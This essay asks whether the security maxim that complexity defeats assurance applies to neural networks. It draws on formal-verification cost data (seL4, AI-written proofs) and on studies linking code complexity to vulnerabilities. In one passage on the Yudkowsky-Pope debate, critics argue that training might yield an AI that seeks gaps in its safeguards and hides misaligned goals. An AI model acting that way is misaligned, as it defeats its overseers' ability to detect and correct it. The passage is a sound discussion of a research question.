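# Does complexity defeat assurance in neural networks?

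## The maxim and the claims it contains

In computer security, assurance means justified confidence that a system has a stated property, for instance that no user can read another user's files. The confidence can come from analysis, mathematical proof or testing. Security engineers have long held that assurance gets harder to obtain as systems get more complex, and many of them treat this as close to a law. They formed that view on operating systems and other software that people write by hand. For neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, people write a fairly short training program, and an automatic procedure then sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine the network's behaviour. Anyone who wants a guarantee about a network therefore has reason to ask whether the maxim still holds.

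### Where the maxim comes from

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, two computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the source usually cited. It lists eight design principles for protecting data. The first is "economy of mechanism", which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Levchenko (2017) still taught the principle in *CSE 127*, a university course in computer security, and showed students a scan of the original page.

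Saltzer and Schroeder justified the maxim by arguing that a design error that opens an unwanted path to data does not show up in normal use, because ordinary users do not try improper paths. Finding such errors requires reading the software line by line and physically examining the hardware, which works only when there is little to inspect. They also reported that penetration exercises against many general-purpose systems had all obtained information without authorisation. They attributed this to the negative form of the requirement, which is to prevent *all* unauthorised actions.

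The idea is a little older than the phrase. In 1972 a report to the US Air Force by the firm James P. Anderson & Co. asked that the mechanism checking each access be small enough to analyse and test completely. The US Department of Defense (1985) included that requirement in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (the "Orange Book"). The criteria sort products into classes of increasing trust and focus on the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must be correct for its security to hold. At B3, the second-highest class, the base must be small enough to analyse and test, and the developer must put serious engineering effort into reducing its complexity and excluding code that security does not need. The Department reasoned that the more code the base contains, the harder it is to be confident in it. When a vendor adds security to a finished system, the base spreads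 over most of that system and evaluators can only test it. Something so complex cannot be tested exhaustively, so the Department limited such systems to the lower classes.

Under this scheme, only the trusted part had to be small. In the highest-rated products, most other components could be entirely untrusted. A large system could therefore earn a high rating if its designers found a way to make its security depend on a small core.

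The best-known modern version comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who called complexity "the worst enemy of security" in a trade magazine article, *A Plea for Simplicity* (Schneier, 1999). He argued that security products are valuable for what they prevent, so functional testing reveals little about them, and the only way to evaluate security is to analyse the system. Analysis gets harder with every additional option, function, interface and interaction, including interactions between separate products. His example was macro viruses, which had turned word processors into a security problem. His claim that no amount of beta testing can ever uncover a security flaw is too strong, since the penetration exercises of the 1970s uncovered many. Saltzer and Schroeder make the more defensible claim that a system's good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence about its behaviour under attack.

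### Three claims

These texts run together three claims that can come apart.

The *cost claim* is that the work of obtaining assurance grows faster than the system. The texts state only that analysis becomes harder, and none gives a growth rate. The rate matters because a maker could budget for ten times the work on a system ten times as large, but if that system needed a hundred times the work, large systems would mostly go unexamined. It would count against the claim if a series of finished proofs or audits showed effort per unit of size staying level or falling as size rose.

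The *flaw claim* is that more complex systems contain more exploitable flaws. Schneier asserted this as well, describing the bugs in operating systems, applications and security products as a direct result of their complexity, but he gave no counts. Even at a constant rate of flaws per thousand lines, large programs would be harder to defend, because they would contain more flaws and an attacker may need only one. The claim would be false if larger or more intricate systems had no more exploitable flaws than simple ones, after allowing for the extra attention that attackers give to popular software. It would be weakened if intricacy did not help predict flaws once size was taken into account.

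The *ceiling claim* is that beyond some level of complexity, useful assurance is unachievable in practice. The Orange Book makes this kind of claim when it confines sprawling systems to the lower classes. The claim is hard to refute because what is achievable in practice depends on the available tools. One well-assured system above a stated threshold refutes that threshold, but a defender can always name a higher one. The claim is meaningful only if someone specifies the threshold and the level of assurance that counts as useful.

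Someone can accept that complexity makes assurance harder but reject the claim that it sets a limit on what can be assured, betting that automation will reduce the work in each step of a proof faster than systems grow. A system could also have no flaws and still be too complex for anyone to show that it has none.

### Networks, and what one can prove about them

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph) into another (such as a score for each possible label). It consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum *z* through a simple non-linear function. Research on verification usually uses the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which returns *z* if it is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Training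 adjusts the weights and constants, together called the parameters, in many small steps so that the outputs score better on a set of examples.

The ReLUs make the network both powerful and hard to analyse. Without them, any stack of layers would collapse into a single linear function, which is easy to analyse. The network is linear only while each ReLU stays on (positive sum) or off (zero output), and a change in the input can flip some of them.

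An adversarial input is one that somebody has searched for because it makes the network go wrong. In the standard example an attacker alters a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the label changes. The property that rules this out is local robustness. Write *f*ₖ(*x*) for the score the network gives to label *k* on input *x*. The network is locally robust at *x* with radius ε if

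arg maxₖ *f*ₖ(*x*′) = arg maxₖ *f*ₖ(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

In words, no change up to size ε alters the answer. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change, and a radius is meaningful only if the norm is specified. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If every number shifts by 0.01, the change has size 0.01 in the L∞ norm, which measures only the largest single change, and size 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55, in the L2 norm, which measures ordinary straight-line distance.

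Local robustness is a precise specification (a statement of what a system must or must not do), but it doesn't require correct answers. A network that answers "cat" to every input is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which its robustness is guaranteed at a given radius.

Verification and certification are two routes to such guarantees, though the field uses both terms loosely. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a given network. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, and a complete one settles every case if given enough time. Certification only tries to prove the property. It computes a certificate, a guarantee that the network's answer at an input is stable within some radius, often by a fast, conservative estimate. If certification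 fails, the network may still be robust at that input. A successful attack proves that the true safe radius is smaller than the change it used, but an unsuccessful one proves nothing. "Certify" also has an older, broader meaning. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines it as checking the accuracy, correctness and completeness of a protection mechanism.

### Which complexity?

All three claims depend on how one measures complexity. Engineers measure a program's complexity by its lines of code, its branches (points where execution can go one way or another), its interfaces to the outside, or the length of its specification. The count of interfaces is close to what security researchers call the attack surface, which consists of the entry points, exit points, channels and data through which an attacker can act on a system. These measures can rank the same programs very differently. For example,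 a thousand lines with no branches have one path through them, while fifty lines with twenty independent branches have 2²⁰, about a million. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, is the best-documented case for examining which measure tracks the effort assurance requires.

The obvious measure of a network's complexity is its number of parameters. Others are depth (the number of layers), input dimension (how many numbers go in) and the number of unstable neurons. An unstable neuron is a ReLU that may be on or off within the region of inputs under study. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2*a* − *b*), with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4, so the sum is 0.6. If each input can move by 0.1, the sum ranges from 0.3 to 0.9, so the ReLU is on throughout and a verifier can treat it as linear. If each input can move by 0.3, the sum ranges from −0.3 to 1.5, and the verifier may have to consider both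 cases. The number of unstable neurons therefore depends on the input region as well as the weights. With *k* unstable neurons there can be up to 2ᵏ combinations, which is one route to the hardness results for verification.

So a network has no single measure of complexity for assurance. A layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons reading 1,000 inputs has a million weights. Ten layers of 100 ReLU neurons each, reading 100 inputs, have the same number of neurons and ten times the depth, but only about 100,000 weights. Complexity could also be measured by behaviour instead of size, using the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can amplify a change in its input. A huge network can have a smaller Lipschitz constant than a tiny one.

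A fuller specification of an operating system runs to many pages and lengthens as the system gains functions, whereas the formula for local robustness above is the same whether the network has a thousand parameters or a billion. This removes one source of difficulty in verifying large networks. But nobody can write down the property people want from an image classifier, such as recognising every pedestrian, in the form a verifier needs.

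### The dispute over carrying the maxim across

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, holds that people building such systems need to think like security professionals. His argument in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue, rests on a calculation. Suppose a system takes one kilobyte of input per session, which allows roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Random inputs arriving at a billion per second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but somebody who understands the system might find one. The argument applies to anything that searches for bad inputs, of which a hostile person is only the most familiar example.

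His view is subtler than the slogan: he wants the argument for why a system is secure to be simple. A programmer worried about a stolen password file might encrypt it and hide the key, then hide a key to that key, and so on up to seven keys. Each hiding place adds code that may contain the bug that exposes the disk, and an attacker who has obtained two keys probably has a method for getting the rest. The better design stores only a one-way hash, a scrambled version that lets the machine check a password but not reconstruct it, so security no longer depends on the file staying secret. He concedes that two true assumptions are better than one false one. That suggests a further measure, the number of assumptions a safety argument rests on, which need not grow with the size of the program.

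In an undated companion piece, Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, he described the difference between security and ordinary engineering in logical terms. A bridge builder needs to find one design that stands, while a security engineer needs a design that defeats every attack within the opponent's reach, which is harder to achieve and to recognise. (Local robustness is also defined by a "for every" condition.) His example is the German Enigma cipher machine, whose designers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels to scramble it further. This meant that no letter could ever be encrypted as itself, which helped the codebreakers greatly. He concluded that AI safety schemes with many moving parts are less likely to work. Enigma illustrates well how an added part can introduce a flaw, but one case cannot show how often this happens.

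Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of AI catastrophe at around 5%, disputed that the maxim transfers to neural networks. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argued that machine learning is its own kind of thing. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a transformer (the architecture behind language models) with little loss of performance, whereas swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually yields nonsense or a security hole. Doubling a model's size and changing nothing else usually works fine. Larger models also learn faster and are more robust, he wrote, so things often get easier with scale, which is close to a flat denial that the maxim applies. He also pointed to a classifier of nearly 30 million parameters that researchers had trained by adjusting only 40 numbers. He used this to argue that the range of minds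 people might plausibly build is narrow, but it also bears on how to measure complexity, because the parameter count may greatly overstate how much freedom training needs. The result is less helpful for verification, since a verifier still has to reason about the whole finished network.

Pope's other argument is that training has no adversary. A defence that blocks 99% of novel attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time does not lose effectiveness in this way, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, does not adapt to defeat it. He allowed two exceptions. Users attack deployed models, and ChatGPT at the time failed quickly against a clever prompter. A badly misaligned AI would also be an adversary, though he denied that this possibility makes today's research adversarial.

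Pope's evidence is weaker than it looks in one respect, because it shows that networks tolerate changes, such as swapped layers or a doubled size, that nobody chose for their harmfulness. Yudkowsky's calculation concerns inputs that somebody did choose for that reason, and a system can tolerate the first kind of change well but still be fragile under the second. Only Pope's remark about robustness at scale directly addresses the security argument, and Pope gave no figures with it.

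Critics who replied to Pope accepted that the laws of training are neutral but thought this was beside the point. They argued that training searches through possible programs and may produce an intelligence that looks for gaps in its safeguards. The system itself would then be the adversary, and security intuitions would apply from the moment one chooses the training objective. The Arbital article similarly says that the AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, and calls that a large "if". A commenter beneath the article objected that it merges two worries. One is that a system will push hard on exactly the goal people gave it, with results they dislike. The other is that training for one goal will produce a system that pursues a different one. The commenter found caution about the first easy to defend, but thought the article had merely asserted that the second resembles working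 against an intelligent opponent. Yudkowsky's position in the exchange is that training produces a mismatch by default, and that a capable enough system might disguise it. Judging by the two pieces, the commenter's complaint seems fair, although the article's conclusion could still be true even if its argument is incomplete.

Several parts of this dispute can be measured. To test Pope's claim about scale, researchers can attack small and large versions of the same network with equal effort and see which resists better. They can build a defence, let attackers study it, and see whether its success rate falls sharply. They can also record how the computation needed for a proof grows with parameters, depth or unstable neurons. Neither Pope nor Yudkowsky addressed that question, since both were arguing about values and flaws. These measurements will not settle whether training tends to produce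 systems that work against their makers. That question is also empirical, but the robustness of an image classifier provides very little evidence about it.

Pope explained why evidence of this kind is scarce in the wider debate. In computer security, it is easy to tell whether someone has broken a system, but in alignment, people publish a result and then disagree about what it means. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint, accusing Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares of resting a whole book on theory, parables and analogies. Local robustness is unusual in offering a clear fact. Either an input within the radius changes the answer or none does, and anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Such facts have not made the problem easy. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini presented adversarial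 machine learning to alignment researchers as a cautionary tale, showing where they might be in ten years if they followed the same path.

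## What software proofs have cost

The most direct evidence on how much work assurance takes comes from formal verification of software. Engineers write a specification and a proof that the program meets it for every input. A separate program, the proof checker, then accepts or rejects the proof, so success is as clear as it is with local robustness. A few teams have recorded how much work this took.

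### What a machine-checked proof consists of

A research group in Sydney published its first complete proof of seL4, a kernel it had developed, in 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. seL4 is a microkernel, so it contains only basic mechanisms, such as those for controlling memory access and passing messages between programs.

The code is about 8,500 lines, mostly in C. The specification describes in formal logic what every call to the kernel must do, including how it must respond to errors. The group also had to find invariants, which are conditions that hold before and after every call. A typical invariant would be that no program still has access to memory the kernel lists as free. The proof script is a long series of instructions that Isabelle, a theorem-proving program, follows to prove that the code does only what the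 specification allows.

This argument runs through several layers, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017). An abstract specification describes what the kernel does, and a more detailed one describes how. Below them are the C code and the binary, the machine instructions that the processor runs. For each pair of neighbouring layers, the group proved that the lower one behaves only in ways the upper one permits. Because these proofs extend to the binary, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. The group then used only the abstract specification to prove security properties, for instance that no program can change data without authorisation. This was much easier than proving them about the code directly, and the proofs linking the layers show that the properties also hold for the binary. However, the proofs depend on an accurate model of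 the hardware. The model omits caches, the boot process and execution time, so an attacker might still learn secrets by timing the system.

A small proved kernel can protect a much larger system. Boeing ran seL4 on the mission computer of an unmanned helicopter, alongside unverified Linux software. A team of professional attackers, starting with full control of the Linux part, failed to break out of it or disturb the rest. The same team had successfully attacked the original versions of the programme's test vehicles. The Linux software added no work to the kernel proof, which is the saving that the Orange Book's small trusted base was meant to allow.

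People usually say that verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Gernot Heiser (2025) corrected both numbers in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*. People wrote about 165,000 of the lines, and tools generated the rest. The 20 person-years included building reusable libraries, and the verification itself took 11. That is 19 lines of hand-written proof for each line of code, and about 15,000 lines of proof per person per year. The specification has about 4,900 lines. Klein and colleagues judged the whole effort cheaper than conventional certification at the highest level, but about five times as expensive as good ordinary engineering of embedded software.

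### How the work grows

In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) examined finished proofs to estimate how effort grows with size, which a single total cannot show. A large proof consists of thousands of lemmas, smaller theorems that build on one another. For each lemma, they counted the distinct definitions in its statement and the total number of lines needed to prove it. They studied four parts of the seL4 proof and the two largest software verifications in a public archive of Isabelle proofs, which together contain 15,018 lemmas and about 215,000 lines of proof.

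In all six projects, proof size grew with the square of statement size. If *s* is the size of the statement and *P* the number of lines of proof, then

*P* ≈ *a* · *s*²,

where *a* is a constant that varied widely from project to project. In the part of seL4 that deals with invariants, this curve accounted for about 94% of the variation. Heiser finds the result intuitive. To prove that a piece of code preserves an invariant, one has to consider all the state that can affect the code and all the other code that can affect that state. Ten operations and ten invariants make 100 combinations to check, and twenty of each make 400.

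The other half of the estimate is the effort needed per line of proof. Mark Staples and colleagues studied this in 2014, and Klein and colleagues summarise the findings. Across the parts of seL4, total effort rose in proportion to the number of lines written, and a linear fit explained about 91% of the variation. Records of 24 individual contributions gave an equally good fit but noticeably different effort per line. CompCert, a verified C compiler, provides a rough check. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof for it, or 14,000 lines per person-year, which is very close to the figure for seL4. Two projects can't establish a constant, but they suggest that human-written proofs took a fairly stable amount of effort per line.

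If effort *E* is *b* · *P*, the two findings combine to give

*E* ≈ *a* · *b* · *s*².

Klein and colleagues also found that, across kernel calls, the length of the specification rose in proportion to the length of the code. Together, these results imply that a kernel with a similar design but twice the size of seL4 would take four times the work, or 44 person-years. One ten times the size would take 1,100 person-years.

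Klein and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this reasoning. The size of a lemma's statement and the length of a system's specification are different measures, and nobody had shown that the two rise together. Engineers also often state lemmas in more detail than the proof needs, and in most cases the pattern is much weaker unless one discounts the surplus definitions. When Blanchette and colleagues examined the whole Isabelle archive, the square law fitted well in only about 50 of some 200 entries, although software verifications were prominent among those 50. All of this evidence comes from one prover, in which people supply the main steps.

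Specification length also fails to predict proof effort when the mathematics is deep. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line but took centuries to prove, and a short program's correctness could depend on it. Klein and colleagues therefore hope to predict effort only for programs whose specifications are mathematically simple. Local robustness also has a one-line definition, so the length of that definition cannot predict the effort needed to prove it for a large network.

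### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

Researchers often compare verified systems by lines of proof per line of code. Heiser objected to one such comparison, a table in a peer-reviewed paper he did not name. The table listed 20 lines of proof per line of code for seL4 and between 5 and 15 for later systems, which made it look as if verification had become several times more efficient. He reconstructed the sizes behind these ratios, given here in thousands of lines.

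| System | Proof method | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | automated | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

CertiKOS is another kernel, SeKVM is a hypervisor (software that runs several operating systems on one machine), and Ironclad is a set of secure applications and the system software they run on. People supply the steps of an interactive proof, while for an automated proof they supply hints, such as invariants, and a solver searches for the remaining steps. The last column follows from Heiser's figures and the square law.

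His main objection is that the ratio doesn't account for how much the engineers proved. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, one could prove that the output has the right length and is in ascending order. But a function that returned 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the right length, would pass whatever numbers it was given. One could add that every number in the output must occur in the input, but then a function that turned 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 would pass. Ruling this out requires a further condition, that each number occurs equally often in both lists. The specification and the proof get longer with each condition while the code stays the same, so a team that proves less gets a better ratio.

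He also points out that a ratio gives a fair comparison only if its two quantities rise in proportion. If proof size grows with the square of specification size, systems with long specifications will have worse ratios even when their engineers are equally efficient. seL4 has three times as many lines of proof per line of code as SeKVM, but its specification is nearly three times as long. After adjusting for the square law, the two are close.

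CertiKOS does not fit the square law, because it has the shortest specification of the four and the second-longest proof. Its figure in the last column is about six times SeKVM's. With one of the three interactive projects so far out of line, the table gives little support to the square law as a rule for comparing systems. Heiser warned against reading much into so few cases. The systems also cover a narrow range of sizes, from 3,800 to 8,500 lines of code, whereas the Linux kernel has tens of millions.

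Ironclad's low figure fits the expectation that automated proof takes less work. Heiser estimated that it reduces the work by about a factor of five, based on lines he did not claim were good predictors. The table suggests a factor nearer three. He thinks automated tools take little effort when they work, but can handle only fairly simple specifications. In April 2025 he said they had no chance of verifying anything as complex as seL4 soon.

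### Dividing a system into modules

If cost grows with the square of size, dividing a system should save work. Heiser gives the arithmetic. Suppose that verifying a system with a specification of size *S* costs *V* = *c* · *S*², where *c* is a constant. Split it into *k* independent modules, each with a specification of size *S*/*k*. One module costs

*c* · (*S*/*k*)² = *V*/*k*²,

and all *k* of them cost *k* · *V*/*k*² = *V*/*k*. A proof that would have taken 100 person-years takes 10 if the system divides into ten equal parts.

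If designers keep every module at the same size *m* and build larger systems by adding more modules, then *k* = *S*/*m* and the total work is *c* · *m* · *S*, which grows only in proportion to the size of the system. Under ideal modularity, therefore, the work per line stays constant as the system grows, and the cost claim is false.

Heiser calls his own argument vastly over-simplified. Each module's interface needs a specification, so the modules' specifications will together be longer than the original. If they are 50% longer in total, the ten-module proof takes 22.5 person-years instead of 10. Someone must also prove that the modules together satisfy the specification of the whole system. If that means checking every pair of modules, ten modules require 45 checks and a hundred require 4,950, so the work again grows quadratically, this time with the number of modules. The saving depends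 on each module affecting only a few others.

Some systems can't be split into independent parts. Heiser jokes that a microkernel is the "black gunk" left after designers have taken out all the easy parts. Almost everything in seL4 depends on almost everything else, and much of the proof effort went into invariants that span the whole kernel. He adds that every supposedly simpler or more modular equivalent he has seen gave up some generality or speed. The effort a proof takes therefore depends more on the number of connections inside a system than on its length.

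### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, skilled people wrote all large proofs of this kind. Language models have turned out to be well suited to the work because, as Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction*, the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. The checker is a small program, so people can put great trust in it, and they don't need to trust the model or read the proof.

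The AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods firm, carried out the largest project so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The engineers turned existing fuzz tests into statements about every possible input.

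EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, each a small test program that passes its input to a library. The proofs show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). They apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, and assume a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. They do not cover parts of a library that the test program never reaches, or wrong answers that cause no crash. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it had found.

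The input limit of 64 megabytes still allows around 2 to the power of 512 million different inputs. The proofs cover all of them, including the rare bad ones in Yudkowsky's calculation.

The work took a few weeks and produced 180 million lines of proof (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). That is about 1.5 million lines per library, nine times the length of the hand-written proof of seL4. But the property proved, that a library does not crash, is far weaker than the one proved for seL4. The seL4 engineers wrote 4,900 lines to describe what their kernel should do, whereas "does not crash" means the same for every program.

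A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology allows a closer comparison with seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines. Zeldovich also took part in the Anthropic project, so the two results are not fully independent. xv6 was not designed for verification. It runs on several processor cores, and the proof covers its binary on a detailed model of the hardware, including the boot process and sudden power failures. In one example, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of the listed error messages. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

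The proof took 102 days, including the time to build its framework. If both authors worked on nothing else, that is at most about one person-year, compared with 11 for seL4. The proof has 1.6 million lines, or 240 per line of code, so a person-year yielded roughly a hundred times as many lines of proof as it did for seL4. The stable rate for hand-written proofs is therefore no longer much of a guide to the human work involved.

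The tenfold saving is approximate because the two kernels' guarantees differ. The xv6 proof includes hardware details that the seL4 group left out. It does not show that the system will ever produce any output, or that private data cannot leak from one program to another. The seL4 group proved the absence of such leaks in later work. Still, xv6 is close enough to seL4 to cast doubt on Heiser's 2025 forecast that nothing truly like seL4 would be verified at significantly lower cost soon. His separate prediction about automated solvers still stands, because the agents used an interactive prover and did the work that people used to do.

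Other groups have obtained similar results. At Google DeepMind, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified the reference implementation of the protocol that protects messages in the Signal app. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about unmodified machine code. One of the properties they verified is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 worked on programs for ordinary x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model than those of RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, described a proof that covers a complete Linux program from start to finish, and credited a combination of frontier models and expert guidance.

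People still do a substantial part of the work. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an earlier test by the formal-methods company Galois, the model completed many difficult steps alone but needed a human "project manager". Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan and helped design the intermediate layers and specifications, and their instructions to the agents totaled three times the length of their paper. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, most of the human time went into making the definitions and theorem statements clear enough for people to check.

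That checking matters because a proof checker cannot check whether a theorem expresses what its authors meant. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Keles (2026), who is optimistic about the technology, points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs and that people use the term "formally verified" for very different things. The Signal project's trusted specifications and processor model total about 26,000 lines, and an error in them could make a valid proof worthless.

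### A lower price or slower growth?

AI has clearly lowered the price of a proof, but it may not have changed how cost grows with size, which greatly affects what people can afford to verify. Suppose the price falls tenfold, as the comparison of seL4 with xv6 suggests, and cost still grows with the square of size. The same budget then covers a system only about three times as large (√10 ≈ 3.2). A system a thousand times the size of seL4 would have 8.5 million lines, still fewer than Linux, and verifying it on the same budget would require a millionfold fall in price. If cost grew in proportion to size, a thousandfold fall would be enough.

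*lf-lean*, by the firm Theorem, describes using AI to translate material from one proof language to another, with machines checking the results. It reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification. It also argues that human oversight stays constant as the number of tasks rises, because people write one general rule that generates the specification for every task. But the tasks were similar statements from a textbook. A hundred separate small tasks lack the interactions that made seL4 so laborious to verify, so the result provides little evidence about a single system a hundred times as large.

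A better reason to expect human effort to grow more slowly is that machines could write the proofs while people write only the specifications. Human effort should then follow the length of the specification, which in seL4 rose in proportion to the code. For a fixed property such as the absence of crashes, the specification could grow even more slowly. The computation spent on finding proofs might still grow with the square of size, or faster. Agents also still need good structure. Kaashoek and Zeldovich relied on modularity, choosing a logic that let the agents reason about one function, processor core or device at a time. Their kernel is also smaller than seL4, so it provides no evidence about how much work larger systems would take.

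The Anthropic project could supply that evidence, because it applied one model and one property to programs of many sizes. Plotting the computation spent on each entry point against the size of its compiled program would show how the computation grows with program size. The plot would need to include the targets that Claude could not prove, whose specifications Anthropic is also publishing. If those were mostly the largest programs, leaving them out would make the growth look slower than it is.

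## Complexity and flaws in shipped software

Most software ships without a proof of correctness, so its flaws are known only once somebody finds them. Researchers therefore use repair records to test whether more complex code has more flaws. They mark every part of a large program that developers later changed to fix a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and check whether those parts were more complex than the rest.

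### Are complex parts more vulnerable?

In *Is complexity really the enemy of software security?*, Shin and Williams (2008) compared nine measures of code complexity with the record of security problems in Mozilla's JavaScript engine, which runs the small programs embedded in web pages. The strongest correlation was 0.30, on a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. A correlation of that size means that one ranking accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other.

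The link was not due to chance, but it was too weak to be much use. *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (2011), by Shin, Meneely and colleagues, later reported that a model Shin and Williams had trained to pick out vulnerable functions in the same engine missed more than 79% of them. The model still classified over 90% of functions correctly, but that figure means little because vulnerable functions are so rare that a model can score well by calling almost every function safe.

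The 2011 study covered two much larger programs: 34 releases of the Firefox browser, each with over two million lines of code, and a version of the Linux kernel with over three million. Fewer than 1.4% of the files in either had needed a security fix. Shin and colleagues computed 28 measures for each file. Some described its complexity, such as its length, branches and links to other files. Others described code churn (how often and how heavily developers had changed the file) or developer activity, such as how many people had worked on it. At least 24 of the 28 differed between vulnerable and other files in the expected direction, so the vulnerable files were more complex on average.

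Predicting which files are vulnerable is a harder test than comparing averages, because averages can differ even when most individual files look alike. The target was to catch at least 70% of the vulnerable files while raising false alarms on no more than 25% of the others. On Firefox, models that used only complexity caught 76 to 86%, with false alarms on 22 to 34%. On Linux, these models met the target in none of 100 test runs, while models based on code churn or developer activity met it more than half the time.

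Even the better models flagged many files with no known vulnerability. Suppose that 14 files in 1,000 have known vulnerabilities, and that a model flags 85% of them and 24% of the rest. It flags about 12 vulnerable files and 237 others, so fewer than one in twenty flagged files has a known vulnerability. For one Firefox release, the model given the most information flagged 2,640 files. At a day per file, one engineer would need more than seven years to inspect them.

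The Firefox figures also allow a test of whether intricacy matters once length is taken into account. The complexity models flagged between a fifth and a third of the files, but those files contained 74 to 85% of all the lines. In effect, the models were picking out the longest files. Suppose the flagged files contain a share *L* of the lines and a share *V* of the vulnerabilities. Their density of vulnerabilities per line is then *V*/*L* times the average. Shin and colleagues published the saving in lines read compared with choosing files at random, which is

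*s* = (*V* − *L*)/*V*, so *V*/*L* = 1/(1 − *s*).

For the complexity models on Firefox, *s* ranged from −3% to 7%, so the flagged code had between 0.97 and 1.08 times the average density. For the models that used development history, *s* ranged from 16% to 42%, which gives 1.2 to 1.7 times the average. On Linux, the ratio was about 1.08 for complexity and at least 1.4 for history. Per line, the code flagged as complex was therefore hardly more vulnerable than the rest, while heavily changed code clearly was. This fits the weaker version of the flaw claim, in which flaws simply accumulate with length.

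Windows Vista, with more than 40 million lines of code, gave similar results. *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, 2010) compared its binaries, the compiled files that make up the system. The number of vulnerabilities in a binary correlated at 0.292 with how often engineers had edited it, at 0.281 with its lines of code and at 0.276 with its total cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through its code. Because that total is summed over the whole binary, it partly measures length. The highest complexity of any single component correlated with the number of vulnerabilities at only 0.207.

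With all the measures combined, the Vista model found about one vulnerable binary in five. The Firefox models erred the other way, catching most of the vulnerable files but raising many false alarms. Some of the difference probably arises because Shin and colleagues discarded safe files from the Firefox training data until it held equal numbers of safe and vulnerable ones, which makes a model more likely to flag a file.

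Zimmermann and colleagues got better results from a model that ignored complexity and used only the list of other binaries that each binary relied on. This model found 40% of the vulnerable binaries, and 60% of those it flagged were vulnerable. They explain that a program's dependencies indicate its purpose. Programs that connect to the internet share certain dependencies and also face more attacks. Of the 66 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in Vista, attackers could exploit 46 remotely.

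The records of software proofs suggested that connections inside a system drive effort more than length does. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture Coupling and Software Vulnerabilities*, Lagerström, MacCormack and colleagues (2017) tested whether connections also predict flaws. They examined 16,268 files of Google's Chrome browser, 290 of which developers had changed to fix 185 vulnerabilities. They counted how many files each file depended on, directly and through chains of other files. They also recorded whether each file belonged to Chrome's core, a group of files that all depend on one another, at least indirectly, and make up 44% of the code base. All these measures correlated with vulnerability, but so did length, branching and churn. The kinds of connection overlapped so much that the researchers could not separate their effects. They also described the earlier literature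 as mixed, with one study of Microsoft products finding no significant relation between complexity and vulnerabilities.

### Size, churn, age and attention

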